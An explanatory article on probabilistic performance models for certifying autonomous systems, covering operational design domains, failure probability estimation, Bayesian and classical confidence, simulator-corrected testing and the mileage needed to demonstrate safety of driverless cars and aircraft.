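# Characterising how and when autonomous systems fail with probabilistic performance models

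## What a probabilistic performance model is

A probabilistic performance model is a mathematical description of how likely an autonomous system is to fail under given operating conditions. The system may be a driverless car, a ship, a warehouse robot or an aircraft that lands itself. Engineers build these models from driving and flight records, simulations and tests of single components. Regulators weigh the resulting probabilities along with other evidence when deciding whether a system may enter service.

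Every autonomous system will sometimes fail, so the certifier (the official or body that approves it) needs to know how often, under which conditions and in what way. An overall failure rate covers only how often. Describing the conditions and the ways of failing takes some vocabulary and notation.

### The basic quantities

The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the designers intend the system to operate, such as road types, weather and speeds. In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) propose that the maker of an autonomous aircraft list all these conditions and their expected proportions. Adding the proportions makes the list an *operational model*, $p(x)$, which is a probability distribution over conditions $x$. Analysts fit this distribution to data or take it from expert judgement.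 A condition can be something simple, such as "fog", or a sequence of sensor errors, one for each moment of a flight.

The *failure indicator* $f(x)$ equals 1 if the system fails under condition $x$ and 0 if it does not. Someone must first decide what counts as failure, often by setting a threshold on a measurement. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from aircraft collision avoidance, where a failure occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

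The *failure probability* is the expected value of $f(x)$ when $x$ comes from the operational model. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, write it as an integral:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[f(x)] = \int p(x)\,f(x)\,dx$$

The integral adds up the probability of every condition under which the system fails. If the list of conditions is finite, the integral is an ordinary sum.

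In an invented example, a camera system finds the runway for a cargo aircraft on its landing approach, and a failure is an approach on which the system does not find the runway. The air is clear on 90% of approaches and foggy on 10%. In clear air, the chance of failure also depends on whether a low sun is straight ahead of the camera, and in fog it depends on whether the runway lights are on.

| Air | Detail | $p(x)$ | $f(x)$ | Share of all failures |
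|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | No sun ahead | 0.898 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear | Low sun ahead | 0.002 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Fog | Runway lights on | 0.092 | 0 | 0 |
| Fog | Runway lights off | 0.008 | 1 | 0.8 |

The failure probability is 0.002 + 0.008 = 0.01, or one approach in 100. The *failure region*, the set of conditions under which the system fails, consists of the two rows with a 1. The last column is the *failure distribution*: the operational model restricted to the failure region and rescaled so that it sums to one,

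$$p(x \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{p(x)\,f(x)}{P_{\text{fail}}}$$

*Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) uses the same construction for whole driving trajectories, with an indicator in the numerator and a normalising term in the denominator. For the runway camera, this means that if a failure occurred, the odds are four to one that the aircraft was in fog over an unlit runway.

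The example also has two *failure modes*, glare and lost contrast. Reliability engineers use the term narrowly. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) follows a standard text in distinguishing a failure (the event in which an item stops performing a required function) from a fault (the state that follows). It uses "failure mode" only for a description of how the fault shows itself. With learned systems, nobody may be able to identify a faulty part, so it is more practical to define a failure mode loosely, as a group of failures that share a pattern or a cause.

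### One rate, or a model that varies with conditions

A *failure rate* is the expected number of failures per mile, hour or other unit of operation. For the runway camera it is 0.01 per approach. Splitting that figure by weather gives the smallest possible performance model:

$$P(\text{fail} \mid \text{clear}) = \frac{0.002}{0.9} \approx 0.0022, \qquad P(\text{fail} \mid \text{fog}) = \frac{0.008}{0.1} = 0.08$$

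The camera is about 36 times as likely to miss the runway in fog as in clear air.

Now take a rival camera that misses 1% of runways whatever the weather. The two have identical failure rates, and a certifier who saw only the rates would have no reason to treat them differently. But a rule against landing in fog cuts the first camera's failure probability from 1% to 0.22% and does nothing at all for its rival. Send both to an airport with fog on 40% of approaches and the ranking flips: the first camera now fails with probability 0.6 × 0.0022 + 0.4 × 0.08, or about 3.3%, while its rival stays at 1%. (This sum takes for granted that low sun and unlit runways are as common within each kind of weather as before. Moving a performance model to a new place always involves some assumption of this sort.)

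Something close to this happened in California on November 11, 2026, when the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from freeways, removing freeways from their operational design domain. Three of the cars had driven into a closed construction zone on Route 101, and a day later another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard" but let them keep driving on surface streets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports the ban alongside Waymo's claim that its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer serious ones.

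The good average and the ban are compatible because an average over all miles can hide a weakness that shows up only near road works. They also rest on different failure indicators. Waymo says the Route 101 incident involved no injury or collision, so it scores 0 if $f(x)$ counts crashes and 1 if $f(x)$ counts entries into closed work zones. The department's stated reason was recurrence, not a failure probability. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the November incidents followed similar ones in May and the corrective measures taken after those. Waymo had also recalled or paused cars that drove into flooded streets and cars that passed stopped school buses. A per-mile crash rate would not have identified road works, flooded streets or stopped school buses as conditions where the cars fail.

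### Three tasks of safety validation

Safety validation is the work of checking whether a system behaves safely in the setting where it will operate. Corso and colleagues divide it into three tasks, which look like this in the notation above:

- Falsification: find any $x$ for which $f(x) = 1$.
- Most-likely failure analysis: find the $x$ that maximises $p(x)$, subject to $f(x) = 1$.
- Failure probability estimation: compute $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[f(x)]$.

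In their survey, $f$ instead stands for the simulator's dynamics, and a failure is any trajectory that violates a stated safety property. The survey covers black-box testing, in which the tester feeds in conditions and observes outcomes without using any knowledge of the system's internals. The input $x$ is usually a sequence of disturbances, such as a pedestrian stepping out, a gust or a noisy range reading. Sitorus and colleagues address the same three tasks for ships, whose subsystems come from different suppliers who may conceal the internals.

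Falsification is the least demanding of these, since it needs no operational model. It suits developers, who want to find unanticipated failure modes. It gives a certifier only weak evidence, because almost any complex system fails under some sufficiently strange condition. Most-likely failure analysis uses $p(x)$ to filter out very improbable failures. Only the estimate of failure probability can be compared with an *acceptance criterion*, the level of risk at or below which an authority judges a system acceptable.

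Corso and colleagues allow a system to be deemed safe if either an adequate search has found no failure or its estimated failure probability is below an acceptable threshold. A system can meet one criterion without meeting the other. The runway camera would pass a threshold of 2%, but it fails the search criterion because any tester who tries an unlit runway in fog will see it fail. Conversely, a black-box search that finds no failure makes failure less likely but does not rule it out.

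Finding one failure, even the most likely one, also tells engineers little about the others. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) criticises falsification methods for focusing on a single example or mode when autonomous systems often fail in several unrelated ways. In the runway camera example, suppose the engineers record fog more finely and split "fog, lights off" into ten equally common bands of visibility. Each band then has probability 0.0008, so the most likely single failing condition becomes low sun in clear air, at 0.002, even though fog still accounts for four in five failures. Redrawing the categories changes which failure is most likely but leaves the failure probability at 0.01.

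For this reason, Moss and colleagues estimate the failure probability from the start. A method that does this must also approximate the failure distribution, so it finds failures along the way and can identify the most likely one it has seen. However, it needs many runs to estimate the probability of rare failures accurately.

### Chance and lack of knowledge

In the table above, each row either always fails or never fails, so the only randomness is in which row comes up. Without the "detail" column, the camera fails on 8% of foggy approaches, seemingly at random. Statisticians call this kind of variation *aleatory*. Further testing measures it more precisely but does not reduce it. The amount of aleatory variation depends partly on what $x$ records. If $x$ includes whether the lights were on, the 8% separates again into cases that always fail and cases that never do.

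The outcome can remain random however much detail $x$ records. Moss and colleagues ran their method on a simulated agent that locates itself from noisy observations, where the same starting point can lead to failure on one run and success on the next. For such systems, $f(x)$ becomes the probability of failure at $x$, a number between 0 and 1, and the integral for $P_{\text{fail}}$ stays the same.

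*Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more tests shrink it. A tester who has seen four failures in 50 foggy approaches can't be sure that the true failure rate is 8%; it could well be 4% or 15%. A *surrogate model* can track this uncertainty separately. It is a statistical model that takes little compute, which testers fit to a limited number of runs and use in place of the real system. The surrogate of Moss and colleagues outputs a predicted chance of failure $\hat{f}(x)$ and a standard deviation $\hat{\sigma}(x)$ for each condition. Far from any test, the prediction is about 0.5 with a large $\hat{\sigma}$, which reflects only the lack of tests there. A prediction of 0.5 with a small $\hat{\sigma}$ means that the condition lies on the edge of a failure region, or that the system fails about half the time there.

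If a performance figure is bad because of chance variation, somebody has to change the system or restrict where it operates, whereas more testing may be enough for a figure that is merely uncertain.

### Two meanings of confidence

Suppose the makers of the runway camera improve it and then fly 300 independent test approaches, typical of real operation, with no misses. What can they now claim about the new camera's unknown failure probability $\theta$?

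A classical statistician asks how probable the test result would be for a given $\theta$. If $\theta$ were 1%, the chance of 300 clean approaches would be $0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$, and it would be smaller for any larger $\theta$. The makers can therefore state with 95% confidence that $\theta$ is below 1%. The 95% means that, over many test campaigns, bounds computed this way would be too low at most one time in 20. It is not the probability that this camera's $\theta$ is below 1%, because classical statistics treats $\theta$ as fixed but unknown and assigns it no probability.

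A Bayesian assessor does assign probabilities to the possible values of $\theta$. The assessor starts with the probabilities held before the test, called the *prior*, multiplies them by the probability of the test result under each value, and rescales so that the total is 1. With a prior that treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, 300 failure-free approaches give a probability of about 95% that $\theta$ is below 1%. The classical figure is about the same, so the two statements are easy to confuse.

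With a different prior, the Bayesian and classical results no longer agree. Suppose a sceptical assessor thinks the camera fails either 2% or 0.1% of the time, and gives the 2% rate a prior probability of 99%. The probability of 300 successes in a row is about 0.0023 at the 2% rate and 0.74 at the 0.1% rate. After seeing such a run, the assessor should assign a 24% probability to the 2% rate, which leaves a 76% probability that the camera meets the 1% mark. The classical statement is unchanged because it doesn't use a prior. A certifier would prefer to have the Bayesian figure, but it is no more reliable than the prior used to calculate it.

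One study can use both kinds. Moss and colleagues fit a Bayesian surrogate, and for systems with random outcomes they then put a classical 99% confidence interval around the estimated failure probability.

### Why learned components need statistical evidence

Aviation has traditionally approved software differently. According to Durand and colleagues, engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it, the test cases that check that code, and the test results. They must also trace all code back to a requirement, so that none is there without a reason.

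Machine learning breaks that chain. A neural network may have millions of parameters, which training adjusts to fit example data, and no single parameter corresponds to a requirement. The requirements are also hard to write in full. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) points out that nobody can write down every way a runway may look in all weather and light. Developers use millions of images instead and hope that these cover what the written requirements leave out.

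The industry and its regulators accept this diagnosis. In *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE described the low-level design of a learned component as "not directly traceable to functional needs". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wrote in its machine learning guidance that existing development assurance methods do not suit learning processes.

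Mathematical proof works for small networks, but Durand and colleagues find it too slow for the networks that aircraft need. Most proof methods also cover errors in individual pixels but miss changes such as brightness. Durand and colleagues therefore propose to treat the network as a black box and use its measured performance to compute its failure probability over the whole operational design domain, much as engineers qualify hardware by testing it.

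Nobody in this literature thinks an estimate of failure probability is enough on its own. Durand and colleagues report EASA's position that such an estimate is necessary but not sufficient. The draft that SAE International and EUROCAE presented in August 2025 takes a "performance-based approach", but it keeps the usual hazard analysis and excludes systems that continue learning in service. It also bars learned components from functions whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic, where a trustworthy failure probability would be most useful.

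## The data and assumptions a model needs

The runway camera's failure probability took one line of arithmetic because the table already listed the conditions, their frequencies and the outcome in each. For a real system, engineers have to find those inputs. They also have to define failure, and if they can't run enough real tests, they need a simulator. All of these inputs rest on assumptions, and some errors carry over almost fully into the final figure.

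### Listing the conditions

Engineers usually build the list of situations from attributes such as weather and time of day. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) treats every combination of attribute values as a separate situation, so rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night give eight situations. Ten attributes with five values each give almost ten million, and no test fleet will encounter most of them.

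A missing attribute does more harm than a list that is too long. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025), a procedure based on EASA's guidance, counts a domain as complete only if it includes every safety-relevant attribute. But nobody can check a list for attributes they haven't thought of. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), Song, Nouri and colleagues collected 12 open questions about testing self-driving systems from practitioners at one carmaker and had five practitioners rate them. One of the two top-rated questions, at 4.4 out of 5, was how to argue that testing is complete for an end-to-end system, in which a single learned model turns sensor data into driving. The team's literature search on that question found 159 papers, of which they kept one.

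### Estimating how often each condition occurs

The obvious way to estimate $p(x)$ is to count how often each condition occurs in the log. If 4 of 200 logged approaches were in fog, the estimate is 2%, but the log is so small that a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 5%.

That range matters a great deal. Take a much better runway camera, which fails on 1 in 100 foggy approaches and 1 in 100,000 others. With fog on 2% of approaches, its failure probability is

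$$0.02 \times 0.01 + 0.98 \times 0.00001 \approx 0.00021$$

If fog is really present on 5% of approaches, the figure becomes

$$0.05 \times 0.01 + 0.95 \times 0.00001 \approx 0.00051$$

Both calculations assume the same camera, and the log can't be used to distinguish between them. With an acceptance criterion of 0.0003, the camera would pass only if the frequency of fog were below about 2.9%.

An error in a condition's estimated frequency matters in proportion to how much the system's failure probability differs in that condition. This camera is a thousand times as likely to fail in fog as in clear air, so each extra percentage point of fog adds about 0.0001 to the overall failure probability. Doubling the clear-air failure probability would add only 0.00001, so the makers should concentrate on estimating how often fog occurs and how the camera performs in it.

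A language model's expected score also depends on the mix of tasks it is given. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. A user whose tasks are 90% like the first test and 10% like the second should expect a score of about 87%, compared with about 59% if the proportions were reversed.

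Expert judgement can fill out a thin log. An expert who believes that fog occurs on 5% of approaches, and holds that belief as firmly as if it came from 100 observations, in effect adds 5 foggy and 95 clear approaches to the count. The combined estimate is 9 in 300, or 3%. The weight of 100 is hard to defend, however, and so is the 5%. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), on teams of language models, describes a more cautious approach, the imprecise Dirichlet model. The assessor fixes only the total weight $s$ of prior belief and lets it fall on any condition. If $m_k$ of $M$ logged cases fall under condition $k$, its estimated frequency then lies between

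$$\frac{m_k}{M+s} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{m_k+s}{M+s}$$

With $s = 2$, the fog estimate ranges from 2.0% to 3.0%. This interval reflects only the choice of prior, and sampling error adds further uncertainty.

A specification can supply $p(x)$ before any logs exist. The maker can declare the expected proportions, as Durand and colleagues propose for aircraft, or take a sensor's noise level from its specification, as engineers did in a trucking study described later. This $p(x)$ describes intended use, so someone has to compare it with actual use once the system is running.

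Training data are a poor substitute for any of these. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components*, point out that developers often balance their data so that the system learns every category well. If half the camera's training images showed fog, an analyst who took $p(x)$ from them would put the failure probability at 0.005, about 24 times too high. Estimating $p(x)$ requires only recordings of conditions, not of whether the system succeeded or failed. Zhao and colleagues suggest using recordings from earlier applications, or simulations that experts then rescale. They also suggest updating the estimate during operation, with a detector for sudden changes.

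### Defining failure and labelling outcomes

Estimating $f(x)$ requires outcomes, and someone must judge each one. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a safety monitor in a driverless car, which either allows or blocks the manoeuvre planned by the main software. The monitor can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. What happens after it allows a manoeuvre usually shows whether it was right. But when it blocks one, the car brakes and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so a safe outcome doesn't show that the braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened from the log, including how other road users would have reacted, so some of the outcomes treated as observations are the output of another model.

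The log should also record the type of each failure. Salako and Muhammad calculated how many failure-free decisions an assessor needs after a single failure to regain 95% confidence in the monitor, under the least favourable prior beliefs that the evidence permits. In one case, separating misses from false alarms made this number about a thousand times larger. If the assessor's evidence allowed that one type of failure might be practically impossible, and that type then occurred, no number of further failure-free decisions was enough. If the log does not record failure types, the assessor can compute the confidence for every possible split of the failures between misses and false alarms and report the lowest.

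Labels for the operating condition matter just as much. Herd and colleagues tested an object detector on dashboard-camera images and measured its *recall*, the share of people in the images that it found.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 |

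The estimate adds one imaginary success and one imaginary miss to each row, which stops a very small sample from giving 0 or 1. Pooled recall is 0.653, but recall in fog at dawn or dusk is 0.25, based on only 22 observations. Mislabelling can also easily distort such a small row. If someone mislabelled just 1% of the clear daytime observations as fog at dawn or dusk, the same formula would put recall there at about 0.51, making the weakness look roughly half as large. Where the condition is uncertain, Herd and colleagues split each observation between situations. For example, a miss with an 80% chance of being in fog and a 20% chance of being in clear air counts as 0.8 of a miss in fog and 0.2 in clear air.

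### From cells to a failure probability

Weather categories are too coarse for image classifiers, which can get one image right and a nearly identical one wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore divide the input space itself into very small cells. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extended the method to a physical ground robot. If $\mathrm{Op}_i$ is the probability that an operational input falls in cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the probability that the classifier gets an input from that cell wrong, the overall probability of misclassification is

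$$\lambda = \sum_i \mathrm{Op}_i\,\lambda_i$$

The fog calculation is this sum with two cells, while the demonstration uses 62,500 cells. The demonstration's inputs are points in a square with sides of length 1. Each point belongs to one of two classes, which could stand for red and green traffic lights.

1. **Divide the space.** Every input in a cell should have the same correct label. Points of different classes in the data came no closer than 0.004013, so the team used cells with sides of 0.004.
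2. **Weight each cell.** The team estimated the density of operational inputs by kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth bump on each recorded point and adds up the bumps. A cell's weight is the density at its centre times its area.
3. **Estimate misclassification in each cell.** The team drew random points from the cell, ran the classifier on them and counted the errors. This requires the correct label. If the cell contains labelled data, they give the label. If their labels conflict, the method sets $\lambda_i$ to 1. If the cell is empty, the label is whatever the classifier itself predicts most often there.
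4. **Sum.** The team multiplied the two estimates for each cell and added the products. The variance of the total comes from the variances of the estimates, on the assumption that all of them are independent.

The misclassification probability was 0.0049, compared with an unweighted average over cells of 0.0030. The weighted probability is higher because the classifier makes most of its errors near the middle of the square, where operational inputs are also most common.

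The error rate on ordinary test data was 0.018, almost four times the model's estimate. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to the classifier's robustness, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change its answer. The rule for empty cells may also contribute. If the classifier is wrong about every point in an empty cell, they all count as correct under its own majority vote, and $\lambda_i$ is 0. Zhao and colleagues concede that the rule fails in regions where the classifier does worse than chance, and suggest paying people to label inputs there.

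The upper bound that Dong and colleagues published is also inconsistent with their variance, so one of the two is wrong. They give 0.004899 as the 97.5% bound, barely above the estimate. Their formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate, and their variance of 0.000004 means a standard deviation of 0.002, which would put the bound at about 0.0088.

Photographs have too many pixels to divide into cells this way, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For a simulated underwater robot, Dong and colleagues trained a network to compress each camera image into eight numbers, estimated frequencies in that smaller space and evaluated a random sample of cells. The accuracy of the weights depends on whether the compression keeps the information that affects the classifier's output.

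### Dependent samples

Most of these calculations treat test outcomes as independent draws from $p(x)$, but real outcomes come in clusters. Suppose the makers of the runway camera flew their 300 clean approaches ten a day for 30 days, and each day's weather determined all ten results. They would have only 30 independent trials, and the 95% upper bound on the failure probability would be about 9.5% instead of 1%. The fog row in the detector study has a similar weakness, because each person in an image counts as a separate trial and several of the 22 people may have stood in the same patch of fog.

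Salako and Muhammad studied cases where an assessor is unsure whether a system's successes are independent. They allowed for the possibility that one success makes the next more likely, and calculated the lowest confidence the evidence could justify that the failure probability is below 1%. As failure-free decisions accumulated, this confidence rose at first and then fell towards zero. A mediocre system would also produce a very long failure-free run during a long spell of easy conditions, so the assessor eventually needs evidence from different conditions. The results apply only between significant changes to the software or its surroundings, because either can alter the probabilities.

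### Simulators and paired tests

Simulation can supply varied conditions cheaply, but simulators have errors. Zhao and colleagues accept simulated evidence if the developers can justify its fidelity, cover enough scenarios and run some real tests to check it. Road vehicle approval rules also set credibility requirements for virtual tests.

Real tests can do more than approve or reject a simulator, because they can measure its error. Suppose the runway camera fails on 3% of 10,000 simulated approaches. The makers fly 100 approaches for real and simulate the same 100. The camera fails on 4 in the simulator and 6 in the air. The simulator has understated failures by 2 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 5%. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, give the general form:

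$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i - \beta G_i) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta G'_j$$

$F_i$ is a real result, $G_i$ is the simulated result for the same conditions, and the $G'_j$ are $k$ further simulated results. The factor $\beta$ sets how far to trust the simulator, and was 1 in the example. With the best choice of $\beta$, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right)\mathrm{Var}(F)$$

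where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated results. If $\rho$ is 0.9 and simulation is plentiful, one real test does the work of about five. If $\rho$ is 0.5, it does the work of only 1.3.

Experiments on a robot arm gave smaller savings. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) had the arm pick up and place toy kitchen items, with 60 paired trials in each analysis. Their method saved over 25% of the real trials at a correlation of 0.72 and over 20% at 0.59. In a third setting, with a correlation of about −0.05, simulation saved no trials. The savings are smaller than the variance formula predicts, partly because the method fixes $\beta$ at 1. Badithela and colleagues also warn that Luo and colleagues' approach can give confidence intervals that are too narrow, because it estimates the variance from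 the same small sample. In one of their checks, the intervals missed the true value more often as they added simulations.

Neither method helps much with very rare failures. If the true failure probability is 0.0002, there is a 98% chance that 100 real flights will include no failures, leaving almost no data for correcting the simulator. Good correlation between simulated and real results reduces the number of real tests needed by a constant factor, perhaps five, but the number available may be thousands of times too small.

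*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction locally to decide which real tests to run. It addresses the problem that failures in a simulator often do not occur on the real system, and vice versa. The method fits a surrogate model to the few real results. For each candidate condition, it then applies the formula above to nearby conditions, using the surrogate's predictions in place of real results. It runs real tests where the corrected prediction indicates poor performance and where it has done little testing, and refits the surrogate after each batch.

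This method found up to twice as many failures as competing methods for the same number of tests. On a driving-perception task where correlation was about 0.5, adding the simulated results raised the share of failures that the surrogate recognised from 18% to 49%. On a motion-planning task where correlation was about 0.15, the simulated results helped little. In two of the four tasks, the "real" system was a simulation, so those tasks provide no direct evidence about real hardware. The correction also leaves any bias in the surrogate unchanged, as Parashar and colleagues acknowledge. Because the method deliberately selects conditions where it predicts failure, the share of its tests that fail does not directly measure the failure probability in operation.

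### Conditions nobody listed

The frequencies in $p(x)$ add up to 1 over the listed conditions, so any unlisted condition has a probability of zero. Adee (2023), in *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, calls complete ignorance of a condition "ontological uncertainty" and holds that nobody can rule it out for cars on open roads. In a case study of vehicle detection by lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), the experts' list included occlusion, reflections and weather. Statistical tests on the missed vehicles then pointed to traffic density, which the experts had left out.

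One reply is to restrict the domain, which works best when the restriction uses a measured quantity. A rule against landing in fog doesn't cover smoke, but a rule against landing in visibility below 800 metres covers both, even if nobody thought of smoke. It still doesn't cover unlisted hazards that leave visibility unchanged, such as fresh paint on the runway.

Another approach is to assume that the camera always fails in conditions absent from the log. A rule devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If a log of 10,000 approaches contains 12 conditions that each occurred once, the chance of meeting a new condition on the next approach is about 0.0012. Including these assumed failures raises the camera's estimated failure probability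 from 0.00021 to about 0.0014, and most of that total comes from conditions that nobody has described. The estimate holds only if future approaches resemble those in the log, so it doesn't cover a new type of runway light introduced next year. It also counts only differences that the log records.

A monitor for unfamiliar inputs can reduce that figure. If it catches 90% of new conditions and the aircraft then always climbs away safely, the unlisted part shrinks to 0.00012. But the makers can measure the 90% only on unfamiliar inputs they thought to test, so the original difficulty remains, though it is smaller. The monitor may also miss a new condition that resembles familiar ones.

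### Inputs chosen by an attacker

An attacker chooses inputs rather than drawing them from $p(x)$. Low sun ahead of the original runway camera had a probability of 0.002, but someone with a strong enough lamp could produce the same glare whenever they liked. The probability of a failing condition therefore hardly matters if a capable attacker can cause it.

Worst-case analysis fits this situation better. A formal proof can guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter the classifier's answer to a given image. As described earlier, such proofs suit only small networks, and a guarantee about pixel errors does not cover the lamp. Dong and colleagues add that the region these methods can prove safe is usually smaller than one of their cells. The cell-based model offers little protection against an attacker because it measures the share of inputs in a cell that the classifier gets wrong.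 An attacker needs only one such input, and a cell with one in a million still scores very well.

Developers can also train a classifier on hostile inputs, though it then performs somewhat worse in normal operation. When Dong and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the error rate on ordinary test images rose from 8.5% to 16.3%. For their ground robot, a standard accuracy score for detecting traffic signs fell from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they warn that a drop this large can make the system less reliable overall.

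Restricting the domain helps to the extent that it keeps attackers away, for example with a fence around the runway. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs stops careless attackers, but a careful attacker can search for inputs that fool both the classifier and the monitor.

It is also possible to put attackers into the model. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs is hostile, the failure probability becomes

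$$P = (1-\varepsilon)\,P_{\text{ordinary}} + \varepsilon\,P_{\text{attack}}$$

With one hostile approach in 10,000 and an attack that always works, the better camera's figure rises from 0.00021 to about 0.00031. Unlike the frequency of fog, which is stable, $\varepsilon$ can jump the day after someone publishes a working attack. The same attack may then work on every aircraft that carries the camera, so the failures would happen together, which an average per approach would not show.

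## Estimating a failure rate from miles or hours of operation

The most direct way to estimate a failure rate is to operate the system in real conditions, count the failures and divide by the miles or hours. This needs little of the modelling described so far. Engineers don't have to specify $p(x)$, because real traffic and weather supply the conditions in roughly their true proportions. The drawback is the amount of operation required. A few million miles can be enough for ordinary crashes, but for deaths on the road or catastrophic failures in the air, the test may take longer than the product's lifetime.

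### The Bernoulli and Poisson models

The *Bernoulli model* treats every mile as a separate trial that ends in failure with the same probability $p$. The chance of driving $n$ miles without a failure is then $(1-p)^n$, as it was for the runway camera's 300 clean approaches. When $p$ is tiny, this is almost exactly $e^{-np}$. The *Poisson model* starts from that approximation and does away with the separate miles. If failures occur at a rate of $R$ per mile, the chance of exactly $k$ failures over a distance $\tau$ is

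$$P(X=k)=\frac{e^{-R\tau}(R\tau)^k}{k!}$$

It may seem odd to apply chance to conventional software, which responds to the same input in the same way every time. In 1993 two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, traced the randomness to the surroundings, which feed the program an unpredictable series of inputs. If a program handles $K$ inputs an hour and gets each one wrong with probability $p$, the probability of at least one failure in $t$ hours is

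$$1-(1-p)^{Kt}\approx 1-e^{-Ktp}$$

A flight controller that handles ten inputs a second needs a per-input failure probability $p$ of about $2.8\times10^{-15}$ to keep its failure probability on a ten-hour flight to one in a billion.

Both models assume that the failure rate is constant, that failures are independent, and that neither the system nor its surroundings change. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) accept that these assumptions may not hold for driverless cars, which get software updates during testing and then move to new cities. They argue that a constant rate could still be a reasonable first approximation, because a simple safety subsystem built without machine learning might catch so many errors that the car's overall failure rate stays steady while the learned software changes. They do not consider an earlier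 study's finding of roughly constant accident rates enough to justify the assumption.

A measured failure rate may no longer apply when conditions change. For example, the same runway camera failed at a higher rate at a foggier airport. Failures may also not be independent, because every car in a fleet runs the same software. One bad update can cause a dozen failures in a night, and the Poisson model, which assumes independent failures, then understates the uncertainty.

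### The failure-free test

Suppose an authority will accept at most $A$ failures per mile. If the true rate were exactly $A$, the chance of driving a distance $\tau$ without a failure would be $e^{-A\tau}$, and for a worse car it would be smaller. To limit the chance that an unacceptable car passes to $\alpha$, the makers set $e^{-A\tau}=\alpha$ and solve for the distance:

$$\tau=\frac{-\ln\alpha}{A}$$

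For 95% confidence, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and $-\ln\alpha$ is almost exactly 3. The cars must therefore drive three times the average distance between failures that the authority accepts, without a single failure.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the RAND Corporation, applied this to American roads. In 2013, human drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so

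$$\tau=\frac{2.996}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the required distance. Reported injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same test for injuries takes only 3.9 million miles. For a catastrophic failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour, a figure often quoted for airliners, the formula gives about 3 billion hours, which would take a thousand aircraft flying continuously about 340 years.

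Allowing no deaths makes this the shortest fixed-length test, but systems safer than human drivers will often fail it. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 22% chance of none. Even a fleet ten times as safe would fail about one time in four.

The makers can plan for some failures by choosing a distance at which the probability of $k$ or fewer, at the limiting rate, is still only 5%:

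$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\frac{e^{-A\tau}(A\tau)^i}{i!}=0.05$$

| Deaths allowed | Distance needed (million miles) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 |
| 1 | 435 |
| 2 | 578 |
| 3 | 711 |

The makers have to pick the row before they start. Suppose they plan for no deaths, see one, and decide to continue to 435 million miles. A car exactly at the limit then has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the strict rule that a failure ends a failure-free test. If the failure is serious enough, the makers must modify the system and begin a new test from zero.

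Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet must drive to prove itself better than human drivers by a given margin. If $\lambda_0$ is the human rate and $\lambda_1$ the lower rate of the cars, the distance is

$$n=\lambda_1\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta}}{\lambda_0-\lambda_1}\right)^2$$

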